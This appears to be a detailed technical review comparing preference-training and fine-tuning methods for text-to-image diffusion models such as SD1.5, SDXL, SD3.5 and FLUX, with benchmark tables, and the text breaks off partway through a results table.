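- For **faithfulness to the prompt**, Seedream 3.0, a generator from ByteDance, made both pictures. The winner came from the original description and the loser from one with altered details, such as the lighting or the number of objects. The prompt itself decided the label.
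- For **written text**, the pictures came from Qwen-Image, HiDream-I1, Seedream 3.0 and FLUX.1-dev. Text-recognition software chose the picture with the correct words, and a vision-language model settled the cases where both or neither had them.
- For **people**, Li and colleagues took 80,000 existing pictures, many with faulty anatomy, and made 120,000 more with eleven generators. Each competed against a Seedream picture for the same prompt, and one vision-language model picked the winner.
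- For **composition**, a Seedream picture competed against one from Qwen-Image, HiDream or Midjourney, and three vision-language models voted.
- For **aesthetics**, the opponents were existing pictures from a collection made with DALL·E 3, and the same three models voted.

Asking about one quality at a time makes the labels less ambiguous, but the winning image can still be worse in other ways. An image that wins on composition can have ugly hands, and the loss rewards those too. Only the category for faithfulness to the prompt was designed to keep the other differences between images small.

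To check the labels, 18 people judged samples of 40 pairs from each image category. The automatic labels matched the majority vote in 84.0% of image pairs, while the average person matched it in 74.9%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no large-scale comparison with human labels and that the dataset may contain the automatic judges' biases. Voting among these judges can reduce their individual errors but not the errors they share. *DeDPO* (2026) addresses this problem by using a small set of human labels to correct the bias in a larger set of automatic ones.

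Li and colleagues trained each target with SFT on the winners and then with preference training on the pairs, but left out the written-text category for SD1.5. They set $\alpha$ to zero in the preference stage, which made it ordinary Diffusion-DPO. In the next table, DPG-Bench measures faithfulness to long prompts, "text" is the share of words spelled correctly in the picture, and "people" is the percentage of pictures in which GPT-4o found the anatomy correct.

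| Target | Measure | Before training | After SFT | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD1.5 | GenEval | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| SDXL | GenEval | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| SD3.5 Medium | GenEval | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| | DPG-Bench | 84.24 | 84.24 | 87.71 |
| | Text | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| | People | 73.25 | 77.50 | 85.25 |
| FLUX.1-dev | GenEval | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| | DPG-Bench | 83.84 | 83.59 | 87.31 |
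| | Text | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.69 |
| | People | 80.00 | 81.75 | 88.75 |

All four targets improved, and DPO brought further gains after SFT on every measure in the table. SFT had badly damaged FLUX's spelling, but DPO made it better than it was before SFT.

The best $\alpha$ on this dataset was close to zero, and for SD1.5 and SDXL any value between −1 and 1 worked about equally well. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the data are clean and balanced, and they suggest using the best $\alpha$ to test any preference dataset. But they found $\alpha = 8$ by training the original SD1.5 on Pick-a-Pic v2, and $\alpha \approx 0$ by training a version already given SFT on the new winners. SFT alone could have changed the best $\alpha$. They could have separated the two explanations by searching for the best $\alpha$ on Pick-a-Pic v2 after SFT, but they did not.

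### What the pictures do without the labels

One of Li and colleagues' tests shows how much the new labels matter. They fine-tuned SD1.5 on both the winners and the losers, so the labels played no part, and again left out the written-text category. The table shows the gains over the original model from this run and their other SD1.5 runs. The gains for Pick-a-Pic v2 are averages over four sets of test prompts, while those for the new dataset come from 300 prompts from each of those sets, so small differences between the two datasets mean little. HPS is multiplied by 100.

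| Training of SD1.5 | PickScore | HPS v2.1 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic v2: Diffusion-DPO | +0.38 | +1.2 | +0.22 |
| Pick-a-Pic v2: Poly-DPO with $\alpha = 8$ | +0.86 | +3.5 | +0.59 |
| New dataset: DPO without SFT | +0.62 | +1.4 | +0.46 |
| New dataset: SFT on winners and losers | +0.85 | +3.7 | +0.59 |
| New dataset: SFT on winners | +1.03 | +4.0 | +0.66 |
| New dataset: SFT on winners, then DPO | +1.30 | +4.7 | +0.84 |

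SFT on winners and losers together gave more than 80% of the gain from SFT on winners alone. SD1.5 is so much weaker than the newer generators that even their losing images are good examples for it. This result supports the claim that the old images are too weak, but suggests that cleaner labels contributed less, at least in the SFT stage. A strong target such as FLUX gains less from losing images, so the labels may matter more for it.

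Better data also didn't make up for the weaknesses of the standard loss. Without SFT, DPO on the new pairs improved SD1.5 more than Diffusion-DPO on Pick-a-Pic v2 did, but less than Poly-DPO on Pick-a-Pic v2, on all three metrics. PickScore may favour models trained on Pick-a-Pic, since it was trained on preferences from the same users, but that doesn't explain the HPS result. The run on the new data may also have needed different settings. Still, these results make it hard to maintain that the old pairs are hopeless.

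Li and colleagues also ran DPO on SD3.5 Medium with one category at a time, after SFT on all five. The pairs for faithfulness to the prompt gave the highest DPG-Bench score, 88.55, compared with 87.71 for all five categories together. They also improved spelling more than the pairs made for written text did (0.67 against 0.63). The same generator made both pictures in each faithfulness pair, and the pictures differed mainly in the details that the altered prompt had changed. Pairs with few irrelevant differences may therefore work better, whichever generator made them.

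### What this means for images from other generators

Most of the pictures that improved these targets came from other models. Li and colleagues do not name SD1.5 among the generators. SDXL, SD3.5 Medium and FLUX.1-dev each made about 10,000 of the pictures of people, and FLUX.1-dev also made some of the pictures with written text. Seedream 3.0 contributed to nearly every pair outside the written-text category. The targets improved after this training, which suggests that pictures from another generator are not harmful in themselves. SD1.5 improved even when trained with DPO but not SFT, so the gains did not depend on first moving the model closer to the new pictures.

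This is good evidence against the strong form of Lu and colleagues' conjecture, but it doesn't show that the source of the pictures is irrelevant. Pairs of FLUX's own pictures, with equally good labels, might have helped FLUX even more. Some of the improvement may also come from imitating Seedream, whose pictures probably won in a large share of the pairs. Imitating a better generator is useful, but it differs from learning what people prefer, and it stops working once the target is as good as the source.

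The comparison with Pick-a-Pic v2 can't show which improvement mattered most, because the new dataset has higher resolution, different prompts, automatic labels and newer generators all at once. A Dreamlike pair might be poor training data for FLUX because its pictures date from 2023, because its label comes from a single click, or because the prompts are short and repetitive. The results are compatible with any of the three explanations.

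Li and colleagues came closer to varying only the generator when they prepared a public version of the dataset. Because of licensing restrictions, they replaced Seedream's pictures with pictures from FLUX.2-dev, which has the same developer as FLUX.1-dev. After SFT and DPO, FLUX.1-dev did worse with the public version than with the original, scoring 0.76 rather than 0.79 on GenEval and 0.51 rather than 0.69 on spelling. SD3.5 Medium's spelling score fell only from 0.70 to 0.68, and its DPG-Bench score rose. These results suggest that a related source isn't a great advantage, but a different panel of vision-language models labelled the public version, and two models from one developer don't necessarily make similar pictures.

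## When supervised fine-tuning first helps and when it harms

Li and colleagues ran SFT on the winners before preference training. Lu and colleagues recommend the same order as a remedy for reference mismatch, following advice in the original DPO paper for language models. They say it suits cases where the dataset's images are better than those the target model generates. This condition matters because SFT on the winners of Pick-a-Pic v2 improves SD1.5 but makes SDXL worse.

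### What SFT does to the reference

SFT before Diffusion-DPO moves both the model that preference training will change and the model against which it measures the change. Lu and colleagues write the new reference as

$$p_{\text{ref}} = \arg\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x_0^w,\,c)}\big[\log p(x_0^w|c)\big]$$

which is the model that gives the winners the highest probability. With unlimited data and training, it would produce pictures in the same proportions as the winners and keep nothing of the original target.

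The earlier four-image example shows the effect. The target model almost always makes C or D, the data compare only A with B, and 90% of people prefer A to B. In the table, "brief SFT" stands for a mixture of 80% original model and 20% winners, and DPO uses $\beta = 1$.

| Model | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original target | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.499 | 0.499 |
| After brief SFT | 0.181 | 0.021 | 0.399 | 0.399 |
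| After complete SFT | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| After complete SFT and DPO | 0.988 | 0.012 | 0 | 0 |

Complete SFT removes the mismatch, because the reference now makes only pictures that appear in the data. That means it no longer makes C or D, which helps if A is better than they are and does serious harm if A is worse, but nobody compared A with either. The votes also count twice, because SFT makes A nine times as common as B and DPO then multiplies that ratio by nine again.

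As a rough rule, if SFT moves the target a share $s$ of the way towards the winners, its average quality changes by

$$s\,\big(Q_{\text{winners}} - Q_{\text{target}}\big)$$

where $Q$ is the average quality of each set of pictures. The losers don't appear in this formula. A winner can be far better than its loser and still drag the target down. A neural network doesn't mix two sets of pictures this neatly, and "quality" covers several things that can move in opposite directions. But the rule makes a prediction that researchers can check by running the same SFT on a weak target and a strong one.

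### One dataset and two targets

Lu and colleagues, citing the Diffusion-DPO paper, say the images in Pick-a-Pic v2 are better than SD1.5's but worse than SDXL's. If so, SFT on the winning images should improve SD1.5 and harm SDXL. The next table gives their median scores for the HPDv2 test prompts, multiplied by 100.

| Training on Pick-a-Pic v2 | SD1.5: PickScore | SD1.5: HPS | SDXL: PickScore | SDXL: HPS |
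|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.72 | 26.65 | 22.76 | 28.61 |
| SFT on winners | 21.65 | 28.03 | 21.52 | 27.47 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 21.27 | 27.43 | 23.13 | 29.17 |
| InPO without SFT | 21.76 | 28.24 | 23.25 | 29.58 |
| SFT, then InPO | 21.89 | 28.52 | not run | not run |

SDXL's PickScore was 2.04 higher than SD1.5's before SFT and 0.12 lower afterwards. On the other two sets of test prompts, SD1.5 also scored slightly higher than SDXL on both PickScore and HPS after SFT. Two models of very unequal strength ended up with similar scores, as one would expect if SFT replaces a model's own quality with that of its training images.

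Resolution may account for some of the damage. The Pick-a-Pic images are smaller than the 1,024 pixels at which SDXL normally works, so the model could have learned coarser detail from SFT regardless of what users preferred. The training settings matter as well. Hong and colleagues also ran SFT on SDXL with the winning images from Pick-a-Pic v2, and their average PickScore fell only from 22.4 to 22.0, HPS v2.1 from 30.0 to 29.6 and the aesthetic score from 6.03 to 5.95. On prompts from the same test set, Lu and colleagues' PickScore fell from 22.2 to 21.0. Both teams found that SFT did harm, as did Fu and colleagues in their tests.

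The claim that the data lie "between" the two models is based on which generators made the images. Nobody in this exchange asked people to compare the winning images with SDXL's own images for the same prompts. The best evidence that the winning images are worse is the fall in SDXL's scores, so it would be circular to cite their low quality as an independent explanation for that fall.

Diffusion-DPO improved SDXL with the same pictures. A stronger model can evidently learn from a comparison between two mediocre images, even though training it to imitate the better one makes it worse.

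### Whether SFT makes preference training work better

Lu and colleagues also report how often an automatic metric scored the InPO model's picture higher than another model's for the same prompt. The figures below are for the HPDv2 test prompts.

| Opponent of the InPO model | PickScore | HPS | Aesthetic score | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original SD1.5 | 86% | 90% | 80% | 66% |
| SD1.5 after SFT | 67% | 59% | 57% | 58% |
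| Original SDXL | 79% | 85% | 56% | 53% |
| SDXL after SFT | 88% | 90% | 67% | 59% |

SFT made SD1.5 much harder to beat and SDXL easier to beat on all four metrics. The paper's running text swaps the two HPS figures for the original models, but its median scores fit the order given here.

For SD1.5, SFT alone clearly beat Diffusion-DPO, with an HPS of 28.03 against 27.43. SFT added little when run before InPO, raising the score by about 0.3 from 28.24, whereas switching from Diffusion-DPO to InPO had raised it by about 0.8. Lu and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement comes from InPO.

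InPO raised the HPS of the original SD1.5 by 1.6, but that of the SFT model by only 0.5. The PickScore gains were 1.04 and 0.25. If SFT helped by reducing reference mismatch, preference training should have achieved more after SFT than before it. Instead, SD1.5 seems to learn much the same things from the same pictures in both kinds of training.

This doesn't rule out a benefit from reduced mismatch. A better model has less left to gain, which could hide such a benefit. InPO may also need SFT less than other methods, because inversion is already meant to find noise that suits the target. Plain Diffusion-DPO after SFT would be a stricter test, but Lu and colleagues give no scores for it on either model. For SDXL, they start from the original weights, without SFT.

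### Photographs as winners

If the winners in the dataset are too weak for the target model, better pictures can replace them. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Preference Labels Fall Short*, used professional photographs to give the model examples of what good pictures look like. They argue that even the preferred pictures in Pick-a-Pic v2 often have local defects or unnatural colours.

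They started with 25,096 photographs from HPDv3 and built the pairs automatically:

1. They kept the 10,475 photographs with above-average colourfulness.
2. For each one, a network that detects eye-catching regions marked the main subject, and an inpainting version of SD1.5 redrew that region from the caption. The photograph became the winner and the partly redrawn copy the loser.
3. They discarded pairs in which the damage was slight, judged by the difference in PickScore, which left 4,041.
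4. They kept the 512 pairs whose photographs had the highest PickScores.

The whole procedure took about 52 hours on one consumer graphics card and no new human labels. Winner and loser share their background and layout, so a pair contains few differences that have nothing to do with quality. (Human taste still enters through PickScore and through the photography sites that supplied the pictures.)

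Photographs may be a long way from what the target produces, so Chen and colleagues move the target towards them before they use the pairs. This first stage isn't plain SFT. It uses Diffusion-DRO, a ranking method from Wu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback*. The target generates its own pictures during training, and the method ranks the photographs above them. Write $\Delta^{\text{photo}}$ for the change in denoising error on a photograph, relative to the original model, and $\Delta^{\text{own}}$ for the change on one of the target's own pictures. The loss is

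$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max\big(m,\; \Delta^{\text{photo}} - \Delta^{\text{own}}\big)\big]$$

Lowering the error on the photograph is the same as SFT. Raising the error on the target's own picture pushes the model away from what it currently does. The target's own pictures have no added noise to recover, so the method uses the noise predicted by a recent copy of the target. This copy must be replaced regularly. Wu, Ruan and colleagues warn that replacing it too often leaves the model no time to learn the difference between photographs and its own pictures, while replacing it too rarely makes the model overfit to an outdated copy.

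The threshold $m$, which Chen and colleagues set to −0.001, stops training on an example once the photograph's error has fallen far enough relative to the other image's error. As in Diffusion-DPO, the loss depends on a gap, but widening the gap beyond that point does not lower the loss further.

The second stage starts from the first-stage model, which also serves as the reference, and trains it on the 512 pairs with ordinary Diffusion-DPO. They train SD1.5 for 1,000 steps of 256 examples each, using each pair about 500 times with fresh noise each time. To limit how much the model changes, they train only a small set of added weights (a technique called LoRA).

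The table compares this with Diffusion-DPO on Pick-a-Pic v2. HPSv3 is the version of HPS trained on HPDv3 and has a different scale. DeQA rates technical image quality. The test prompts differ between the two targets.

| Target | Training | PickScore | ImageReward | HPSv3 | DeQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD1.5 | None | 20.65 | 0.16 | 5.98 | 3.70 |
| | Diffusion-DPO, 851,000 pairs | 21.03 | 0.33 | 6.80 | 3.78 |
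| | Photographs, 512 pairs | 21.04 | 0.38 | 7.33 | 3.96 |
| SD3.5 Medium | None | 22.42 | 0.79 | 10.03 | 4.09 |
| | Diffusion-DPO, 851,000 pairs | 22.70 | 0.97 | 10.79 | 3.96 |
| | Photographs, 512 pairs | 22.80 | 1.08 | 12.77 | 4.26 |

With 512 pairs, the photographs matched or beat a dataset more than 1,600 times as large. PickScore and HPSv3 may overstate this result. Chen and colleagues used PickScore to choose the photographs, and HPSv3 was trained partly on the collection they came from, which may explain some of the large HPSv3 gain for SD3.5 Medium. The photographs also did better on DeQA, which has neither problem, and with a majority of the 18 people in a user study on SD3.5 Medium. Without any filtering or selection of the photographs, SD1.5 scored 20.88 on PickScore and 0.22 on ImageReward, both below Diffusion-DPO.

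Chen and colleagues used Diffusion-DPO to train SD3.5 Medium, a flow-matching model from 2024, directly on the old Pick-a-Pic pairs, without SFT. Its preference scores rose on both sets of test prompts, and only its DeQA score fell. Pairs from older generators can therefore improve a considerably newer model of a different design, at least on automatic metrics, although the model may also have picked up some of the old images' technical faults.

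### Moving the model first

Chen and colleagues also ran each stage alone on SD1.5, then repeated the full procedure with generated pictures as the winners. The winners from Civitai, a website where people share AI-generated images, were ones that had attracted many reactions.

| Training of SD1.5 | PickScore | HPSv3 | DeQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.65 | 5.98 | 3.70 |
| DPO on the photograph pairs only | 20.74 | 6.11 | 3.93 |
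| Ranking stage only | 20.87 | 6.83 | 3.75 |
| Both stages | 21.04 | 7.33 | 3.96 |
| Both stages, Pick-a-Pic v2 images as winners | 21.26 | 7.85 | 3.68 |
| Both stages, Civitai images as winners | 21.57 | 8.67 | 4.01 |

Here DPO helped more after the first stage. It raised HPSv3 by 0.13 when it started from the original SD1.5 and by 0.50 when it started from the first-stage model. For PickScore, the gains were 0.09 and 0.17. These results are consistent with Chen and colleagues' explanation that the first stage reduces a mismatch that had been limiting DPO. With SFT and InPO, by contrast, preference training helped less after the first stage.

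The difference may come from what the pairs contain. Lu and colleagues used the same winners in both stages, so SFT probably taught SD1.5 most of what there was to learn from them. In Chen and colleagues' pairs, the loser is a damaged copy of the winner, so DPO teaches the model about damage, while SFT teaches it the general look of a good photograph. The DeQA scores fit this explanation, since DPO alone achieved nearly all of the improvement in technical quality.

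The evidence is still thin. The gains in PickScore are small, the comparison covers only SD1.5, and the two-stage model trained for longer than the other two. Chen and colleagues also didn't try plain SFT on the same photographs, so nobody knows whether it would have prepared the model equally well without the comparison with the model's own pictures.

The bottom rows of the table complicate the argument for photographs. Generated winners, even those from Pick-a-Pic v2, gave SD1.5 higher preference scores than photographs did. Pick-a-Pic images come from close relatives of SD1.5, so they may be easier for it to imitate. The preference metrics may also favour the look of generated art, since they were trained mostly on judgements of it. Either way, SD1.5 is weak enough that generated images can also be better than its own. SD3.5 Medium would be a more informative test, because the rule about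 quality predicts that moving it towards Pick-a-Pic winners would do harm, but Chen and colleagues tested only photographs on that model.

They did find that their procedure still works when it comes last. It raised every metric when applied to a version of SD1.5 already trained with Diffusion-DPO, and also when applied to a version of SD3.5 Medium trained with FlowGRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that optimises a reward on the model's own pictures. Part of the benefit of showing the model better pictures must therefore come from something other than a better starting point for DPO on the old data.

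### Small curated sets for strong models

Developers of strong models often run SFT on at most a few thousand carefully chosen images. In a typical case, *DiT-Air* (2025) uses only 1,033 captioned images, filtered with two aesthetic-quality models and chosen to cover many kinds of objects and styles.

Startsev, Ustyuzhanin and colleagues (2025), in *Alchemist*, give the most useful comparison across targets. They reduced about ten billion web images to 3,350. Automatic filters removed unsafe, small, damaged and duplicate images, which left 300 million. To choose among these, they sorted 1,000 images into better and worse by hand and fed them to a pre-trained diffusion model with a prompt full of words such as "aesthetic" and "complex". They then identified the activations linking words to image regions that best separated the two groups, and kept the images with the strongest of these activations.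 Finally, an image-captioning model wrote new captions in the style of users' prompts, because early tests had shown that caption style affected the results.

They fine-tuned five models on this set and, as a control, on 3,350 images from LAION-Aesthetics, a public collection of web images that an automatic predictor rated as attractive. The next table gives HPS v2 scores, multiplied by 100.

| Target | Before SFT | SFT on LAION-Aesthetics | SFT on Alchemist |
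|---|---|---|---|
| SD1.5 | 24.3 | 26.0 | 27.0 |
| SD2.1 | 25.3 | 27.8 | 28.2 |
| SDXL | 28.3 | 29.1 | 29.2 |
| SD3.5 Medium | 29.2 | 27.4 | 29.5 |
| SD3.5 Large | 29.8 | 29.4 | 29.9 |

The control, which used web images, showed the same pattern as Pick-a-Pic v2. SFT on LAION-Aesthetics raised the scores of the three older models and lowered those of both versions of SD3.5. (ImageReward also fell for SD3.5 Medium, but rose for SD3.5 Large.) SFT on the Alchemist images improved all five models, by 2.7 and 2.9 points for the two weakest but only 0.1 to 0.3 for the two strongest. So SFT need not harm a strong target if the images are good enough, but the target gains very little by this metric.

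Human ratings showed a larger difference than HPS scores did. Three expert annotators compared images for 500 prompts, and the majority preferred the aesthetic quality of the Alchemist version over the original in 57% to 69% of cases, depending on the model. They preferred its richness of detail in 67% to 81% of cases. Faithfulness to the prompt barely changed.

The gains came with drawbacks for some models. When annotators looked for defects, the Alchemist version of SD3.5 Large won only 41% of comparisons with the original. More elaborate pictures probably offer more opportunities for mistakes. SDXL also moved further from the high-quality Midjourney images that Startsev and colleagues used as a standard. The distance, measured on DINOv2 features, rose from 73 to 97, and the control raised it even further, to 109. A rise like this can mean that a model's pictures have become less varied,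 but it can also reflect a change of style. Alchemist reduced the distance for the other four models, and Startsev and colleagues report no visible loss of diversity with a set of this size.

Chen and colleagues' user study offers a little evidence that training on photographs need not spoil a model's drawings. Most participants preferred the photograph-trained SD3.5 Medium to the original for 11 of the anime prompts and 11 of the concept art prompts. Each category had only 15 prompts, so both figures are 73%.

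Startsev and colleagues did no preference training on these models after SFT. Their results show which images a strong target can safely imitate, but not whether the improved models would then learn more from preference pairs.

### SFT between generator families

SFT is a sensible first step when the winners are better than the target's own pictures for the same prompts. Researchers can check this before training by asking people to compare the two, or with a short trial run of SFT. The answer can differ between qualities, as it did for FLUX.1-dev's GenEval score and its spelling in Li and colleagues' runs. The preference pairs should also resemble the images used for SFT, because otherwise SFT may move the reference model toward images the pairs don't cover and create a new mismatch.

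Under these conditions, SFT on the winners looks like a poor choice for FLUX and the Dreamlike pair. It would reduce the mismatch by making FLUX more like Dreamlike, but the closer FLUX came to Dreamlike, the more of its own quality it would lose. Preference training from the original weights, which Lu and colleagues chose for SDXL, looks safer. SFT on photographs or another excellent set would not lower the quality, but there is no reason to think that it would reduce the mismatch by bringing FLUX closer to Dreamlike's pictures.

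SFT could first bring the target closer to the source when the source generator is unlike the target but at least as good. Li and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev in this situation, largely on winners from Seedream 3.0, but they report no FLUX run without SFT, so its contribution is unknown. The closest evidence is Chen and colleagues' ablation, but it used photographs, a weak target and a ranking loss.

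A proper test would need a source generator about as good as FLUX but with a clearly different look. The experimenter would collect human preferences between pairs of its pictures and train FLUX on these pairs in three ways: directly, after SFT on the winners, and after SFT on equally good pictures from a third generator. If SFT works by bringing the reference model closer to the pairs, the second run should do much better than the third. If the two do equally well and both beat the first, the benefit comes from training on good pictures, largely regardless of which generator made them.

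## Whether the feedback must come from the model being trained

FLUX improved when trained on Li and colleagues' preference pairs, even though other generators had made most of the pictures, so feedback on pictures from the model being trained isn't strictly necessary. Such feedback might still work better, because it avoids reference mismatch at the start of training.

Suppose a researcher wants to train FLUX and has a Pick-a-Pic prompt with its two Dreamlike pictures. The researcher can reuse the pair, keep only the picture the user chose and generate the rejected one with FLUX, or generate both pictures with FLUX and collect a new judgement.

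| Winner | Loser | Cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the dataset | From the dataset | Almost nothing | The judgement may not apply to the target's pictures |
| From the dataset | Made by the target | One new picture per pair, no new judgement | The "loser" may be the better picture |
| Made by the target | Made by the target | Two new pictures and a new judgement per pair, again for every new target | Both pictures may share a fault, and the pair goes out of date as the target changes |

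### The target's own pictures as losers

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation*, let the target supply the losers. Their method, SPIN-Diffusion, trains SD1.5 in rounds:

1. Keep the pictures that Pick-a-Pic users chose and discard the ones they rejected.
2. Have the current model make a new picture for each prompt.
3. Train with a loss like that of Diffusion-DPO, with the user's choice as the winner and the model's own picture as the loser. The model from the start of the round is the reference.
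4. Begin the next round with the newly trained model as both the source of losers and the reference.

The method assumes that the dataset's picture in each of these pairs is better, without anyone comparing the two, which is reasonable for SD1.5. But Yuan and colleagues prove that a model whose pictures have the same distribution as the winners is already optimal for this loss, so the winners limit how good the model can get. If FLUX makes better pictures than the Pick-a-Pic winners, SPIN-Diffusion would lower its quality towards theirs, as SFT did with SDXL.

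The table shows average scores for 500 Pick-a-Pic test prompts, with HPS multiplied by 100. For each prompt, Yuan and colleagues made five pictures and kept the one with the best average score, so these numbers are higher than those in other papers.

| Training of SD1.5 | PickScore | HPS | ImageReward | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.20 | 26.99 | 0.82 | 5.77 |
| SFT on winners | 21.45 | 27.49 | 1.11 | 5.95 |
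| Diffusion-DPO on the human pairs | 21.89 | 27.53 | 1.05 | 5.89 |
| SPIN-Diffusion, round 1 | 21.67 | 27.28 | 1.01 | 6.12 |
| SPIN-Diffusion, round 2 | 21.96 | 27.51 | 1.11 | 6.24 |
| SPIN-Diffusion, round 3 | 22.00 | 27.59 | 1.12 | 6.25 |

Round 1 is the fairest comparison with Diffusion-DPO, because both methods then use the original SD1.5 as the reference. On every metric except the aesthetic score, the model's own pictures were less useful as losers than the pictures people had rejected. The exception means little, because the aesthetic score was higher for the user's choice only 52% of the time in a sample of Pick-a-Pic training pairs. The score may have risen because every winner came from Dreamlike or an early SDXL and every loser from SD1.5, so the loss rewarded any resemblance to the newer models.

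SPIN-Diffusion moved ahead of Diffusion-DPO in the later rounds, but by then it had also replaced the reference model. Kang and colleagues improved SD1.5 without any new pictures by changing the reference model within limits. SPIN-Diffusion's final lead is therefore weak evidence of the value of the model's own pictures.

Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2024) object in *SePPO* that a model's own picture isn't always the worse one. Their method takes each loser from a version of the target saved earlier in training, then decides whether to treat it as a loser by comparing how well the earlier and current versions denoise the winner. Suppose the earlier version's error on the winner is 0.10. If the current version's error is 0.09, the generated picture counts as a loser as usual. If it is 0.11, training lowers the error on both pictures, as though both were winners. They reason that an earlier version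 that fits the winner better than the current one probably makes good pictures too.

This check compares two versions of the model without considering what is in the generated picture. Suppose FLUX makes a beautiful picture and the dataset's winner is a mediocre one from Dreamlike. Training soon lowers FLUX's error on the Dreamlike picture, so the current FLUX fits the winner better than the old one did, and the check makes the beautiful picture the loser. SePPO protects against an unusually good earlier version of the target, but not against a poor dataset.

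Zhang and colleagues also tested, on SD1.5, which earlier version of the model to use, saving a copy every 30 updates. When the original model supplied all the losing images and served as the reference throughout, the scores rose and then fell. Using the latest copy gave better but unstable results, and using a copy chosen at random from all those saved worked about as well and was more stable. Losing images from the starting model alone seem to become less useful quickly.

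### Losers from other prompts

If a target's own pictures make good losers because they show its particular faults, unrelated pictures should be much less useful. *SUDO* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used a picture drawn at random from the training data as the loser, so for a prompt about a cat, a picture of a castle might lose to a picture of a cat. The winners were still the pictures people had chosen in Pick-a-Pic v2. Half of the loss was ordinary SFT on the winner and half was Diffusion-DPO.

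The next table gives their average scores for 500 Pick-a-Pic v2 prompts, with PickScore and HPS multiplied by 100.

| Training | SD1.5: PickScore | SD1.5: HPS | SD1.5: ImageReward | SDXL: PickScore | SDXL: HPS | SDXL: ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.57 | 26.17 | −0.15 | 22.10 | 26.83 | 0.51 |
| SFT on winners | 21.10 | 27.03 | 0.45 | 21.48 | 26.67 | 0.31 |
| Diffusion-DPO on the human pairs | 20.91 | 26.46 | 0.04 | 22.57 | 27.30 | 0.81 |
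| SUDO | 21.23 | 27.33 | 0.71 | 22.34 | 27.89 | 1.04 |

SUDO improved both target models, even though neither had generated the losing images in its training pairs. It also raised SDXL's scores using the same winning images that had made SDXL worse under SFT. The comparison with Diffusion-DPO is less controlled, because Peng and colleagues used the publicly released Diffusion-DPO models rather than retraining them.

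A losing image with the wrong subject mainly teaches the model to follow the prompt, which fits the large gains in ImageReward and in CLIP score, which rose from 35.86 to 37.53 for SDXL. SDXL gained more from the human pairs on PickScore, which is trained on choices between two pictures for the same prompt. Random losing images seem to provide a useful training signal, but not quite the same one as human choices.

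The losing image does have to be a decent picture. When Peng and colleagues made the loser by blurring the winner, SD1.5's PickScore was only 20.80, and when they swapped two squares of the winner instead, it was 20.85. Both scores are below SFT's. Removing the SFT half of the loss hardly changed the results, so the method's gains came from comparing the winner with the loser.

This seems to contradict Li and colleagues' finding that SD1.5 learned little from shuffled losers, but they had already fine-tuned SD1.5 on the winners, whereas SUDO started from the original weights. A model already fine-tuned on the winners gains less from comparisons that mostly push it towards them.

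### Both pictures from the target, with their noise

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Preference Optimization for Rectified Flow with Noise-Tracked Pairs*, had each target make both pictures in every pair. The same group developed InPO, which searches for noise from which the target would have made a stored picture. Their newer method, PNAPO, needs no search because it saves the noise when the target makes the picture. They used it on FLUX.1-dev and SD3 Medium:

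1. From 1.8 million prompts written by users of Stable Diffusion, they removed unsafe and near-duplicate ones, sorted the rest into 100 clusters and took 200 from each.
2. For each of these 20,000 prompts, the target made two pictures from two random noises, in 50 steps each.
3. A reward model, HPS v2.1, scored both pictures. The higher score decided the winner, so no person judged the pairs.
4. The dataset kept the prompt, both pictures, both noises and the difference in score.

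FLUX and SD3 Medium were each trained on image pairs they had generated themselves. The images are on-policy only for the first update, because each update changes the model while the dataset stays fixed.

Saving the noise matters because both targets are rectified-flow models, a type of flow-matching model trained on straight lines between pictures and noise. With $x_0$ for the picture and $x_T$ for the noise, a point on the line is

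$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_T, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

and the network $v_\theta$ estimates the direction $x_T - x_0$. PNAPO measures the change in error for each picture as

$$\Delta = \|(x_T - x_0) - v_\theta(x_t, t, c)\|^2 - \|(x_T - x_0) - v_{\text{ref}}(x_t, t, c)\|^2$$

and puts the difference between winner and loser into the usual sigmoid. Diffusion-DPO for flow models uses the same formula, but with fresh random noise in place of the $x_T$ that produced the picture.

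A simple example shows what goes wrong with random noise. Suppose a picture is a single number, and a perfectly straight model turns the noise $x_T$ into the picture $2x_T$. It turns the noise 1 into the picture 2. Halfway along, the noisy picture is 1.5, and the network correctly estimates the direction as $1 - 2 = -1$.

Diffusion-DPO draws new noise, say −1, for the same picture. The halfway point is 0.5 and the direction is $-1 - 2 = -3$. But this model only passes through 0.5 when it makes a different picture, $2/3$, from the noise $1/3$, and there the right direction is $-1/3$. The squared error is about 7 even though the network's prediction is correct. Subtracting the reference model's error cancels the 7, but the gradient is still misdirected. Training at this point changes how the model makes the picture $2/3$, which the judge never saw.

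Real models do not follow perfectly straight paths, so a line between the stored noise and the picture only approximates the model's path, but it has the same start and end points. Lu and colleagues make this argument with KL divergences, where using the stored noise removes the error in the starting point and leaves only the error in the path.

Stored noise is useful only for the model that used it. Lu and colleagues state that they can't train SD3 Medium on data from FLUX because the noise distributions differ, but they report no experiment on this. Both models start from standard normal noise, so the real obstacle is presumably that SD3 Medium turns the same noise into a different picture. That rules out reusing FLUX's noise, but not training on FLUX's pictures with random noise.

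The table gives median scores for the HPDv2 test prompts (PickScore and HPS multiplied by 100), along with GenEval.

| Target | Training | PickScore | HPS v2.1 | ImageReward | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3 Medium | None | 22.68 | 30.75 | 1.306 | 0.68 |
| | Diffusion-DPO | 22.74 | 31.13 | 1.353 | 0.69 |
| | PNAPO | 22.85 | 31.62 | 1.387 | 0.73 |
| FLUX.1-dev | None | 22.95 | 30.50 | 1.175 | 0.65 |
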